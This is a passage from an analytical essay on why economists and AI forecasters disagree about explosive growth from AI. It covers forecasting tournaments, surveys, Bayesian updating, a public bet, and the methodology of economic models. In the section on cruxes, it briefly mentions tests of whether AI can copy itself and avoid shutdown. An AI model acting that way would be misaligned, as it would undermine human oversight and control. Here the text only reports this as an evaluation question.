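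Bond prices are more useful as evidence against confident forecasts. Anyone who is almost certain of explosive growth within ten years has to explain why so many investors are willing to lend for a decade at a real rate of under 3 percent. That rate is much easier to reconcile with a one in ten chance of explosive growth.

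## Why have forecasting tournaments and debates not produced agreement?

Bond prices combine the beliefs of many investors without showing anyone's reasons. Forecasting tournaments ask people directly for probabilities and arguments, and let people who disagree try to persuade each other. Researchers have tried this on questions about AI, and the two sides barely changed their views.

### The 2022 tournament

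From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It involved 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts. The experts came from various fields related to existential risk, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, so only some of them specialised in AI.

For one question, superforecasters and AI experts estimated the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in a single year before 2100. The median superforecaster started at 5 percent and the median AI expert at 25 percent, according to Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026). Participants then read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a reason to understand its thinking. By the end,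 the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent while the AI experts' was still 25 percent, so the gap had grown from fivefold to tenfold.

The Forecasting Research Institute later scored 38 of the tournament's questions, whose answers were known by mid-2025. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But participants had underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that superforecasters did so especially badly. This is a reason to give their 2.5 percent less weight, but not to adopt the experts' 25 percent, because the growth question also depends on how capable AI affects an economy, which scores on AI tests don't measure.

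### Eight weeks of argument

The tournament covered dozens of questions, so participants may have spent too little time on AI. In April and May 2023 FRI brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading, online discussion and video calls. They debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rather than its effect on economic growth, so the results are only indirect evidence about the growth dispute.

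According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' median forecast rose only from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many participants said they had changed their forecasts for reasons other than the project's arguments.

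FRI also asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. FRI calculated that the answer would close only about 5 percent of the gap between the groups. AI's near-term economic effects did not seem to be a strong crux. They would presumably matter more in a debate about growth, but even there an answer in 2030 might be weak evidence about 2100.

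The groups agreed about some of the technology but disagreed about what would follow. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force determining the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

This kind of result also occurs outside AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026), a survey of scholars who had completed a joint project with their opponents, found that the most common outcome was a better understanding of the problem rather than a clear winner. The survey left out scholars whose projects had collapsed, so it probably makes such projects look more productive than they are.

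### What economists expect if AI progress is fast

A newer survey separates beliefs about AI from beliefs about its economic effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast US economic growth under each scenario. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

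These are the median forecasts of annual growth:

| | Late 2020s, all things considered | Late 2020s, rapid AI progress | Late 2040s, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |

Even the AI experts expected growth far below explosive rates. Cunningham's list of forecasts suggests a much wider gap between economists and AI insiders, probably because people who publish growth forecasts tend to have stronger views than their colleagues. Karger and colleagues found more disagreement within each group than between the groups.

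Cunningham has argued that people mostly disagree about how capable AI will become. But Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run outcomes came mainly from different beliefs about the economic effects of highly capable AI.

Growth forecasts can differ because people disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is or about how much it would raise growth. Suppose that two people both expect growth of 2.5 percent without rapid progress and 3.5 percent with it. If one thinks rapid progress has a 10 percent chance and the other 90 percent, their average forecasts are 2.6 and 3.4 percent. Now suppose that both put the chance at 14 percent, as the economists did on average, but one of them expects rapid progress to bring growth of 20 percent. Their forecasts are then 2.6 and 5.0 percent, about three times as far apart as in the first case, even though they agree about AI's abilities.

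The finding has some limits. Only about 3 percent of the experts whom Karger and colleagues contacted completed the survey. When pooling the forecasts, they also capped growth rates at 10 percent to stop outliers from dominating, which hides the difference between someone who expects 12 percent and someone who expects 30.

AI that surpasses people at *most* tasks may still leave some that only people can do. Two economists could both accept the rapid scenario but disagree about whether machines will ever rewire a house or look after a patient at night. The survey would count this as a disagreement about economics, although it is partly about technology. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* likewise attributes the gap in forecasts largely to economists' belief that weak links seriously limit growth.

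People who are optimistic about AI can still be sceptical about growth. Moll and Imas doubt that double-digit growth is near, but they call themselves "extremely bullish on AI" and think the explosion in its abilities has already begun.

### Weak arguments and starting beliefs

The Asterisk essay attributes the lack of agreement to weak arguments on both sides. Its author is apparently the economist Matt Clancy, a sceptic who had debated explosive growth with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu in 2023 (Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*). The essay criticises the debate for still consisting of the same arguments about bottlenecks, slow adoption and the limits of intelligence. When evidence is weak, people should stay close to what they already believed, and those beliefs come from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI.

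Bayes' rule, the standard formula for changing a belief in response to evidence, makes this precise. It is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19, and 25 percent means odds of 1 to 3. If $H$ is the claim that explosive growth will happen and $E$ is a piece of evidence, then

$$\text{odds of }H\text{ after seeing }E=\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(E\mid \text{not }H)}\times\text{odds of }H\text{ before}$$

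The fraction says how many times as likely the evidence is if explosive growth is coming as it is otherwise. If it is 2, odds of 1 to 19 become 2 to 19, or 9.5 percent, and odds of 1 to 3 become 2 to 3, or 40 percent. Stronger evidence has these effects:

| Evidence is this many times as likely if explosive growth is coming | Someone who starts at 5% ends at | Someone who starts at 25% ends at |
|---|---|---|
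| 2 | 9.5% | 40% |
| 19 | 50% | 86% |
| 100 | 84% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 99.7% |

Evidence has to be 19 times as likely under explosive growth as without it to move a typical superforecaster from 5 percent to 50 percent. Fairly strong evidence can also push people further apart in percentage points, even if they agree exactly on how strong it is. The evidence in the second row widens the gap between the two people from 20 points to 36, and only overwhelming evidence brings them close together.

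Little of the evidence in this debate is that strong. Jones and Tonetti's growth model, for example, produces explosive growth with some inputs and ordinary growth with others. Economists could have written that paper just as easily in a world where explosive growth never happens, so its existence should hardly change anyone's mind. Many weak arguments can add up if they are independent, and ten with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 1,024. But most growth models share the same few equations, so a tenth model that can produce explosive growth adds very little to the first nine.

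The essay's explanation doesn't fully fit the tournament. When the superforecasters moved from 5 to 2.5 percent, they updated as if they had seen evidence about half as likely under explosive growth as otherwise. If the AI experts had read the same arguments in the same way, their median should have fallen from 25 to about 14 percent, but it stayed at 25. Individual forecasts can change a lot without moving the median, but the two groups probably disagreed about how strong the arguments were, as well as starting from different beliefs.

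The follow-up project found such a disagreement. The worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that these arguments help to predict the future. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project, one reader suggested that the worried group relied on theory because it was predicting a break with the past, which history alone could not support. Another reader thought this was probably true, but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Both points seem right, and together they explain why discussing the theory further did so little to persuade the sceptics.

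### Other reasons for the gap

One rival explanation is that the two sides compare AI with different parts of history. In the follow-up, the sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group pointed out that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. In the debate about growth, sceptics can point to over a century of fairly steady growth in rich countries, while their opponents can point to the much longer period over which growth sped up.

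Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the chance of something that has never happened, shows how much this choice can matter. If an event has not occurred in $n$ years, the rule puts the chance that it will occur at least once in the next $m$ years at $m/(n+m+1)$. World growth has never been above 15 percent. Counting from 1870 gives a 32 percent chance that it will exceed that rate between 2027 and 2100, while counting from the year 1 gives 3.5 percent. These figures are close to the two groups' medians, though the forecasters may not have used this method. The rule treats every year as equally informative about the future, which is the point in dispute.

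This explanation fits well with the Asterisk essay, since it could account for the different starting beliefs. Professional incentives are more of a rival explanation. Moll and Imas suggest that some high forecasts reflect motivated reasoning, though they think the main problem is that AI insiders generalise from their own surroundings to the whole economy. Economists have incentives too, since predicting 3 percent growth poses little risk to their careers.

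Incentives can't explain all of the disagreement. The survey's AI experts gave the same median forecast for the late 2020s as the economists, although many of the AI experts work for AI companies. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines* presents two of its own researchers, whose estimates of when milestones such as sustained economic growth above 5 percent will arrive differ by factors of two or three.

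Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, emphasise a different motive, the wish to confirm existing beliefs. They find the lack of agreement in the tournament puzzling if participants were weighing evidence rationally, but less so if participants were looking for confirmation and knew that nobody could soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future, but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were about the long term. The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone can sincerely expect AI to become dangerous only after some decades, but the second is harder to explain without bias.

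Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that the dispute is mainly philosophical. They ask whether AI that matches human intelligence would transform society, which is a broader question than growth. In their view, the answer depends less on technical knowledge than on whether intelligence requires biology, how far ahead anyone can predict, and how technology develops over the long run. They trace the belief in endless acceleration to the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction in the early 1900s and predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025.

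People's views of history clearly affect their forecasts, but calling the dispute philosophical can make it sound less open to evidence than it is. Adams's prediction had a date, so it could be checked, and it was wrong. Most people in the growth debate also don't share the belief in inevitability that Fisher and Severini criticise most. An AI expert who gives explosive growth a 25 percent chance thinks it probably won't happen. Moll and Imas apparently don't dispute the optimists' claims about machine intelligence, and disagree with them about more ordinary matters, such as what people will spend their money on.

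Many people on both sides also agree that a transformation is possible. *AI's economic reckoning* reports that more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed a statement in July 2026 saying that AI "could drive an unprecedented transformation of our economy". People who put the chance at 2.5 percent and people who put it at 25 percent could both honestly sign that statement.

### What a bet can settle

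A bet forces people to name a number and a date, and gives them a reason to be honest. In August 2026 Moll bet against the philosopher William MacAskill on whether American output per person would grow by at least 15 percent in a year by the end of 2033. Moll pays $40,000 if it does, and MacAskill pays $10,000 if it doesn't. Three other people joined on the same terms, bringing the total stakes to $240,000 against such growth and $60,000 for it, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

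The bet's terms address several possible disputes about the result. They name the BEA series that decides the bet and count only humans as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. They also require output per person to be 15 percent above the highest level it had reached up to a year earlier. If a recession cut output per person from 100 to 90 and it rose to 104 a year later, that would be growth of almost 16 percent, but the recovery would not count because output per person would be only 4 percent above its old peak.

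At odds of 4 to 1, someone who cares only about expected dollars should bet on fast growth if they think its chance is above 20 percent, and against it if they think the chance is below that. The bet therefore doesn't show how far apart the two sides are, since one could believe 19 percent and the other 21. The 20 percent threshold is also unreliable, for the same reason as a price in a prediction market. If a dollar were worth half as much to people after such growth, the threshold would be 33 percent. The bet's terms adjust the payments for inflation, but this doesn't solve the problem.

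The result will also be much more informative if the fast-growth side wins. Suppose that one theory implies a 30 percent chance of such growth by 2033, another implies a 1 percent chance, and an economist considers the theories equally plausible. If the growth happens, the economist should, by Bayes' rule, become 97 percent confident in the first theory. If it doesn't, confidence in the second should rise only from 50 to 59 percent, because the growth was unlikely under the first theory too.

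A win for Moll would be even weaker evidence on the tournament's question. The bet ends in 2033, and Moll and Imas make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so someone who agreed with the AI experts' 25 percent forecast could reasonably take Moll's side.

Moll could win the bet even if a transformation happened before the deadline. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the American economy grows by 15.4 percent a year, according to the Bennett School of Public Policy. If the population grew by 0.5 percent a year, output per person would grow by about 14.8 percent, and Moll would win unless growth sped up further before the end of 2033. He would also win if growth reached 8 percent, far above the 4 to 5 percent that he and Imas consider a reasonable baseline. Further bets at 5 and 10 percent would distinguish these outcomes.

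## What is a model worth if it cannot be tested?

Official statistics will settle the bet between Moll and MacAskill by early 2034. Many models of transformative AI will never be tested this way, because they give no dates. Pascual Restrepo's chapter in the NBER volume, for example, works out where wages end up as computing power grows without limit. Economists have argued since the 1950s about what anyone can learn from a model like this.

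### Four accounts of what models are for

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by whether its assumptions are realistic. In his best-known example, formulas from geometry and physics would predict an expert billiard player's shots well, although the player has never worked through them. Similarly, a model in which firms calculate their most profitable price could predict prices even if no manager does the calculation.

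By this standard, a model of a fully automated economy has no demonstrated worth yet. Jones could reject the early innovation models because they made a strong prediction about the post-war period. Most of the models in the AI dispute fit that period equally well and differ only in their predictions about the future.

Gibbard and Varian (1978), in *Economic Models*, raised an objection to Friedman that is especially relevant to transformative AI. Economists often use models to work out what would happen in new circumstances, but a model's past success is a guide to those circumstances only if it succeeded *because* its assumptions were close enough to the truth. The formula for an object falling through a vacuum works for a ball dropped from a roof but fails for a feather. People know this because they have dropped both, but they cannot check a model of an automated economy in the same way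 because nobody has seen one.

Gibbard and Varian divide models into approximations and caricatures. An approximation stays as close to the truth as simplicity allows, while a caricature exaggerates one feature to show its effect. In one of their examples, shoppers either pay to find out which shop is cheapest or pick a shop at random. Nobody shops quite like that, but the model helps explain why shops charge different prices for the same thing. An economist can find out whether to trust such a conclusion by building the caricature in several ways and checking whether the conclusion still holds.

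Growth models pass this test on some points and fail it on others. Trammell and Korinek found that automating production raises growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The effect of automating *research* is much less robust. In Jones's model, a shortage of researchers holds technology back, so AI researchers would remove the main obstacle. In Schumpeterian models, a rival family that Trammell described to Epoch AI, innovators need a temporary monopoly to recover their costs. If innovations arrive too quickly, each one loses its market before it has paid for itself. These models usually treat research as spending on equipment, so taken literally they imply that automating research would change nothing. Trammell thinks Jones's account is closer to the truth, but he sees signs of the Schumpeterian one in the market for language models, where companies spend heavily to take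 the lead and soon lose it to a competitor.

In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) pointed out that redrawing a caricature only compares models with other models, and that something still has to connect them to reality. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which anyone can run on a table. The player scatters two kinds of coin over an eight-by-eight grid, leaving some squares empty. Whenever fewer than a third of a coin's neighbours are of its own kind, the player moves it to the nearest empty square where at least a third are, and continues until no coin needs to move. The coins end up in sharply separated blocks, although the rule never requires more than a third of a coin's neighbours to be of its own kind.

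Sugden thinks of Schelling's grid of coins as an imaginary city, and says that people reason from it to real cities by induction, much as they might reason from one real city to another. The inference is stronger if the imaginary city is credible, meaning that it could have existed given what we know about people. It also helps that both the effect and the cause are familiar, since American cities are segregated and many people probably dislike being heavily outnumbered. With an automated economy, researchers can observe neither the cause nor the effect, so the inference depends entirely on whether the imagined economy seems credible. That is a poor guide, because our sense of what is credible comes from economies in which people do the work.

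*Economic Models as Analogies* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2014) treats a model as one more case to compare with the problem at hand, alongside historical episodes and experiments. A government worried about automation could compare its situation with the mechanisation of farming, the customer-support trial and Restrepo's model, and ask which is most similar. No single case has to match the situation in every respect, but someone has to judge how similar each one is. Aydinonat, in *Economic Models as Argumentative Devices*, objects that this emphasis on similarity neglects the idealisations in economic models, and proposes treating models as arguments instead.

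*Economics* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by the same economists, describes how models can be used to criticise an argument without making a prediction. Suppose a government raises a tax and calculates the extra revenue from current sales. An economist can point out that people will probably buy less at the higher price, without knowing how much less. This identifies a flaw in the calculation without offering another forecast. Gilboa and colleagues say a theory predicts an outcome if every plausible way of modelling the situation leads to it, and criticises an argument if the argument works in only some of those models, or in none.

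This definition fits the growth dispute well. "Very capable AI will bring explosive growth" and "weak links will keep growth near 3 percent" are each true in some plausible models and false in others. Growth theory therefore predicts neither outcome, but it can be used to rebut anyone who thinks either is obvious.

### Theory as a source of counterexamples

Trammell, who builds such models himself, holds a similar view. He told Epoch AI that economic theory is "primarily a destructive project". A theorist can show that a seemingly inevitable outcome isn't inevitable, and empirical work is then needed to find out whether the exception matters in practice.

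Trammell's standard example is the minimum wage. Many people think economics proves that a higher minimum wage causes unemployment, because people buy less of anything that becomes more expensive. He replies that people already know this from shopping and don't need a PhD to learn it. A PhD can teach that the conclusion doesn't necessarily follow, or how to test it. He describes the evidence as messy, with job losses in some cases and none in others.

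Trammell applies the same approach to an argument about AI safety that he once helped develop. As people get richer, an extra dollar is worth less to them and they have more to lose by dying, so they should become willing to give up more consumption for safety. A society that AI made rich would then also become more careful with AI. The long rise in the share of income spent on medicine fits this argument. But the argument assumes that being richer means having more of the same things. If AI also led to new products that were wonderful enough, extra consumption could become more valuable, and people might accept greater danger to get it sooner. Trammell doesn't predict this, and thinks the opposite effect has usually been stronger. His counterexample shows that the reassuring conclusion depends on what kinds of products AI creates.

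A counterexample can also help both sides. In Jones's equation, research can go arbitrarily fast if there are enough researchers. Trammell thinks this must be wrong, because even infinitely many engineers could improve an assembly line only so much in five minutes. That limit seems to favour the sceptics, but large teams are inefficient partly because human minds exchange information slowly. One very large AI system might avoid much of this loss, and research could then speed up by more than the equation implies.

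Trammell thinks growth will more likely than not be about ten times faster than today's at some point in the next fifty years. He expects AI and robots to be able to do what people do by then, and he thinks the remaining arguments for and against explosive growth roughly cancel out.

Halperin gives theory a slightly more constructive role. He told Benzell and Fradkin that he sees macroeconomic models as "mathematically formalized fables". The mathematics keeps the story consistent, and readers can get an insight from it, but he doesn't treat its numbers as forecasts.

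Halperin's own work with Tom Davidson, Thomas Holden and Korinek shows how this works. They model an economy in which AI helps to improve both chips and software. To measure how quickly ideas get harder to find in a field, they divide the growth rate of its researchers by the growth rate of its technology, which is the inverse of the return to research. For chips, Halperin's rough figures are 8 percent and 40 percent a year, which gives 0.2. The result is about 1 for software and 3 for the whole economy, so diminishing returns seem to be weakest in chips.

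Fradkin objected that chips also improved because of software and other tools from outside the industry. Giving chip researchers all the credit makes diminishing returns look weaker than they are, and such spillovers between fields are a central topic of Halperin's paper. Halperin agreed, and said that corrected figures would make a runaway acceleration less likely. He also agreed with Benzell that the parameters would probably change once growth took off. He draws a qualitative lesson from the paper, that diminishing returns slow progress while automation and spillovers can offset them. The paper deliberately leaves out weak links, which makes it a caricature in Gibbard and Varian's sense.

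Halperin looks for predictions that nearly all models share, such as that faster expected growth raises real interest rates. In Maresca's model, however, growth speeds up and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Trammell thinks theory is useful for finding counterexamples like this one.

### Two economists read Restrepo

If people can learn something from a model, reading about it should change their beliefs. Benzell and Fradkin ran a small test of this on their podcast, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* They stated their beliefs about two questions, discussed Restrepo's chapter, and then said how much the chapter had changed those beliefs.

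Restrepo (2025) assumes that computing power can do all economically valuable work and that its supply keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which unhindered growth requires, from supplementary work, such as live music. In his model, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Labour's share of income approaches zero, but wages don't fall below their old level because people could always leave the AI economy and produce for each other as before.

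Benzell first gave a 70 percent chance that average real wages would be higher a century after the arrival of such AI than they are today. At the end he said the chapter had moved him down to 69. Fradkin pointed out that it argues *against* falling wages, so Benzell said 71, and then 69 again. The show notes record 71. By Bayes' rule, moving from 70 to 71 percent means treating the chapter as evidence only 1.05 times as likely if wages will rise as if they will not. Fradkin started at 80 percent on air, but the notes list him as agnostic and record no change in his view.

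Neither of them changed their view of labour's share either. Benzell already thought it was more than 90 percent likely to fall by a very large amount, and less than 10 percent likely to fall below 1 percent within a century.

They had good reasons not to change their views. Restrepo's results describe a limit that the economy approaches as computing power grows forever, while they were asking about the next hundred years. They also doubted the argument that people could go back to the old economy. Benzell noted that AI might have used up the resources people would need, or that investors might have stopped paying for the tools and training that make people productive. The chapter assumes that these problems don't arise, so it provides no evidence about how likely they are.

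The model in the paper on interest rates had affected Benzell much more. He told Halperin that "nothing has moved my priors so much", but then wondered whether it had only changed his definition of transformative AI. Even that would be useful, because people who use the same words for different scenarios can argue for years without noticing the difference.

The test is weak evidence about other readers, because both economists already knew this kind of model and Restrepo had been on Benzell's dissertation committee. Someone who believed that wages must fall whenever labour's share falls could learn much more from the chapter.

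### How conclusions lose their assumptions

Fradkin told Halperin that "you can kind of get anything to happen if you're a good theorist". That freedom does little harm as long as readers remember which assumptions produced the result, but in 2014 Paul Pfleiderer, a finance professor at Stanford, described how readers forget those assumptions.

*Chameleon Models and Their Dangers* (Foss, 2014) quotes the central passage of Pfleiderer's argument. An economist, "Q", builds a model, perhaps only to explore what follows from some assumptions. The assumptions are unrealistic, but not enough for anyone to dismiss them out of hand. Other people then write that "Q shows that X", and some begin to treat X as a plausible claim about the real world. When a critic questions the assumptions, defenders reply that all models have unrealistic ones, or that nobody has yet refuted X. Pfleiderer calls such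 a model a chameleon because people treat it as a description of the world when they want policy advice, and as a harmless exercise when someone criticises it.

One of Pfleiderer's examples was a model in which banks do best by financing themselves almost entirely with debt. The model assumed that banks could remove the risk from their assets, yet the paper presenting it drew conclusions about regulating real banks. He proposes checking a model's assumptions against everything we already know before applying it, even if no formal test is possible.

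Models of an automated economy could easily become chameleons, because nobody will ever refute them. The NBER editors' summary of Restrepo's chapter is a small example, since it left out his assumptions as well as the word "share". Pfleiderer's check is also harder to apply here, because everything we know comes from economies that run on human work. But it still works for what a model implies about the present, such as GATE's figure for how much the world should have invested in AI in 2025.

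Paul Romer, whose early growth model Jones had rejected, criticized a related problem in 2015, which he called "mathiness". He argued that good theory links words and symbols tightly, so a reader knows what each symbol stands for in the real world. Mathiness leaves room to slip from a precise statement about symbols to a loose one about the economy. One of his examples was a model by Robert Lucas and Ben Moll in which people become more productive by learning from others. Romer objected that growth could continue forever in the model only because it assumed that someone was already using every future technology at the start.

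Restrepo defines his terms clearly, but readers can still misunderstand them. At the NBER conference, according to Fradkin, people took "bottleneck" to mean a small step that AI can't yet do, such as supplying a bank account number, and one of the main comments was that Restrepo should choose another word. Restrepo's claim that all bottlenecks will be automated follows from his assumption that computing power can do any work and keeps getting more abundant, but a reader who has the everyday meaning in mind would take it as a forecast that AI will overcome every practical obstacle.

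### A curve between two points

Some assumptions are there because the model won't run without them. GATE requires a figure for the share of tasks AI can do at each level of computing power, which nobody has measured. It therefore assumes that AI trained with some very large amount of computing could do every task, and draws a curve from today's AI to that point. This method comes from an earlier model by Tom Davidson. Trammell told Epoch AI that the method was his biggest doubt about GATE, and that the curve "just seems totally made up". He also doubts that anyone can be confident about the end point.

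In GATE, the shape of the curve relating training computation to the share of tasks AI can do largely determines when the boom begins. Growth can pass 20 percent a year once around 30 percent of tasks are automated. Suppose that AI trained with $10^{26}$ operations can do 10 percent of tasks, and that AI trained with $10^{36}$ could do all of them. If the share rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in computing, it reaches 30 percent at about $2\times10^{28}$ operations. If the gain is instead proportional to the cube of the number of tenfold increases, the share rises slowly at first and steeply later. It then reaches 30 percent only at about $10^{32}$ operations, which is several thousand times as much computing.

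Anson Ho, who interviewed Trammell for Epoch, agreed that the curve is "pretty made up" but asked what modellers could do instead. Trammell suggested waiting until AI has fully automated some kinds of work, then measuring how the automated share grows and extending the trend. Researchers might find, for example, that each doubling in the size of AI models halves the number of tasks left to automate. Trammell admitted that these measurements would come too late if AI went from automating almost nothing to automating everything at once.

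Halperin praised METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete as the first real example of this approach. But extending a trend also requires judgement. He started from a projection by Whitfill and colleagues, who extended METR's trend but allowed for slower growth in computing power. In their projection, AI completes year-long software tasks half of the time by 2039. Halperin then added about six years because most work is unlike METR's tasks, and a few more because users need AI to be right far more than half of the time, bringing his forecast to the late 2040s. So roughly a decade of his forecast comes from adjustments he chose himself.

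### Assumptions that nobody states

*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, an essay by the AI researcher Jan Kulveit, is about assumptions that, unlike the curve in GATE, are so familiar that economists don't mention them. In most models, only people consume, the law protects property, separate firms compete, and there is a clear line between workers and machines. Advanced AI might change all of this. AI systems could own capital and spend money on their own goals, and they could copy or merge themselves, making it unclear how many competitors there were. Kulveit concludes that most economic modelling of such a world is "irrelevant or actively misleading".

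His most concrete example is comparative advantage, which economists often use to argue that people will always have work. A lawyer who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because an hour of typing takes an hour away from legal work worth, say, $300. But this assumes that the lawyer can't be in two places at once. If another copy of an AI lawyer costs $2 an hour to run, nobody will pay more than that to a person who types no faster, and nobody could live on that wage, even though comparative advantage still holds.

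This is a good reply to people who invoke comparative advantage casually, but not to every economist. In Restrepo's model, wages approach the value of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, which is the mechanism Kulveit describes.

Kulveit also calculates that if a conclusion depends on ten crucial questions, and the usual assumption about each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the whole analysis holds in only 0.6 percent of cases. As with the five assumptions of Moll and Imas, this figure is too pessimistic if the answers are related. It also assumes that a wrong answer to any of the ten would overturn the conclusion. In the comments on *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, one reader asked for a model whose conclusions fail in this way. The reader noted that forecasts of explosive growth or a shrinking labour share don't seem to depend on whether AI systems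 also consume things or influence what people want. Kulveit named Acemoglu's ten-year estimate and an essay by Trammell and Patel on inequality as examples, but left the detailed criticism of both to an AI model.

The charge seems strongest against claims about who will be rich. Anyone who predicts that capital owners will receive nearly all income is assuming that governments will still enforce their property rights when machines do all the work, but output could grow quickly whether or not governments enforce those rights.

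An economist who agreed with Kulveit blamed academic journals, saying that reviewers dislike unfamiliar assumptions, so a small change to an established model is much easier to publish. If that is right, some assumptions in this literature are there because they help papers get accepted. Kulveit recommends that economists either include every important consideration, even those from outside economics, or study a narrow question and state clearly where the answer applies. He objects when they present narrow work as a view of the whole future, which is how Pfleiderer's chameleons arise.

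### The precedent of climate economics

Economists have had a similar argument about climate change. To estimate the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide, they use models that link emissions to temperature and temperature to economic losses. The second link, called the damage function, was based on little data until recently, and there is still none from a world 6°C warmer than before industrialisation.

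Martin Weitzman showed in 2012 how much freedom this left. He took a damage function like the one in Nordhaus's climate model, DICE, and added a term that hardly matters at low temperatures:

| Warming | Share of output lost, DICE-style function | Share of output lost, Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3°C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6°C | 7.9% | 50% |
| 12°C | 26% | 99% |

In "Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?" (2013), the MIT economist Robert Pindyck answered "Very little". He argued that the damage functions had no basis in theory or data, and that the models could not be used to assess the risk of catastrophe, which mattered most. He called the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis" and their apparent precision an illusion. He later proposed asking experts directly how likely very large losses were.

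Defenders of the models replied that governments need a number. In 2007 an American court rejected a fuel-economy rule because regulators had given no value to lower carbon emissions, although that value was "certainly not zero". Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock argued in 2017 that regulators should keep using the models and update them as research improved. With a model, critics can also see which assumptions produced the number, as Weitzman's exercise illustrates. Experts who give a number directly may rely on the same assumptions without stating them.

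Meanwhile, other economists had begun to measure damages using random variation in the weather. Melissa Dell, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken found in 2012 that a year 1°C warmer than usual lowers growth in poor countries by about 1.3 percentage points but has little effect in rich ones. Tamma Carleton and colleagues used death records from 40 countries to estimate how many deaths heat and cold cause.

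In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency adopted new damage functions based largely on such research. The government's main estimate of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 rose from $51 to $190. The new evidence raised the estimate substantially, from $76 to $120 with the discount rate held at 2.5 percent. Much of the increase also came from giving more weight to losses in the distant future, a choice that weather data can't settle.

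Better data also did not settle the shape of the damage function. In 2021, Richard Newell, Brian Prest and Steven Sexton tested 800 plausible ways of relating temperature to GDP and found that many predicted held-out data equally well. Models in which temperature affects the *level* of GDP typically implied losses of 1 to 3 percent by 2100. In models where it affects the *growth rate*, the effects compound every year, and the best of these ranged from a loss of 84 percent to a gain of 359 percent. Faulty data from a single country can also distort a result. A 2024 study in *Nature* projected that high emissions would cut world output by 62 percent by 2100. Critics showed that leaving out faulty data from Uzbekistan reduced this to 23 percent, and the journal retracted the study in December 2025.

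Climate economists at least had hot years and hot countries to study. The closest equivalents for AI are jobs and industries that have automated more than others. These could show what the first part of the curve in GATE should look like, but no country has come close to the other end.

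## When is it right to relax the standard of identification?

Economists who study transformative AI can often accurately measure something close to what they want to know, or they can model what they want to know directly and accept a rough answer. The better choice depends on how large the error is in each approach.

### Two kinds of error

Suppose that an economist wants to know how much AI will raise output per worker in customer support once it can handle whole conversations. A large trial of today's assistant puts its effect at 15 percent, with a sampling error (the typical error due to chance) of 1 percentage point. But the future tool will have a different effect. If that effect typically differs from today's by 10 points, the forecast also contains a transfer error of 10. When the two errors are unrelated, they combine like this:

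$$\text{total error}=\sqrt{(\text{sampling error})^2+(\text{transfer error})^2}=\sqrt{1^2+10^2}\approx 10.05$$

A crude model of the future tool with a typical error of 8 points would give a better forecast than the trial. A bigger trial wouldn't change this, because quadrupling the number of workers would halve the sampling error but reduce the total error only to 10.01 points. If the transfer error were 5 points, the trial would give the better forecast, with a total error of 5.1 points. The model is better only if the transfer error is above about 7.9 points.

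The economist can also average the estimates from the trial and the model. If their errors are unrelated, the most accurate average puts 39 percent of the weight on the trial and 61 percent on the model. Its typical error is 6.3 points, lower than that of either alone. But the right weights depend on the transfer error. An economist who wrongly believed it to be 2 points would put 93 percent of the weight on the trial, and the average would have a typical error of 9.3 points, higher than that of the model alone.

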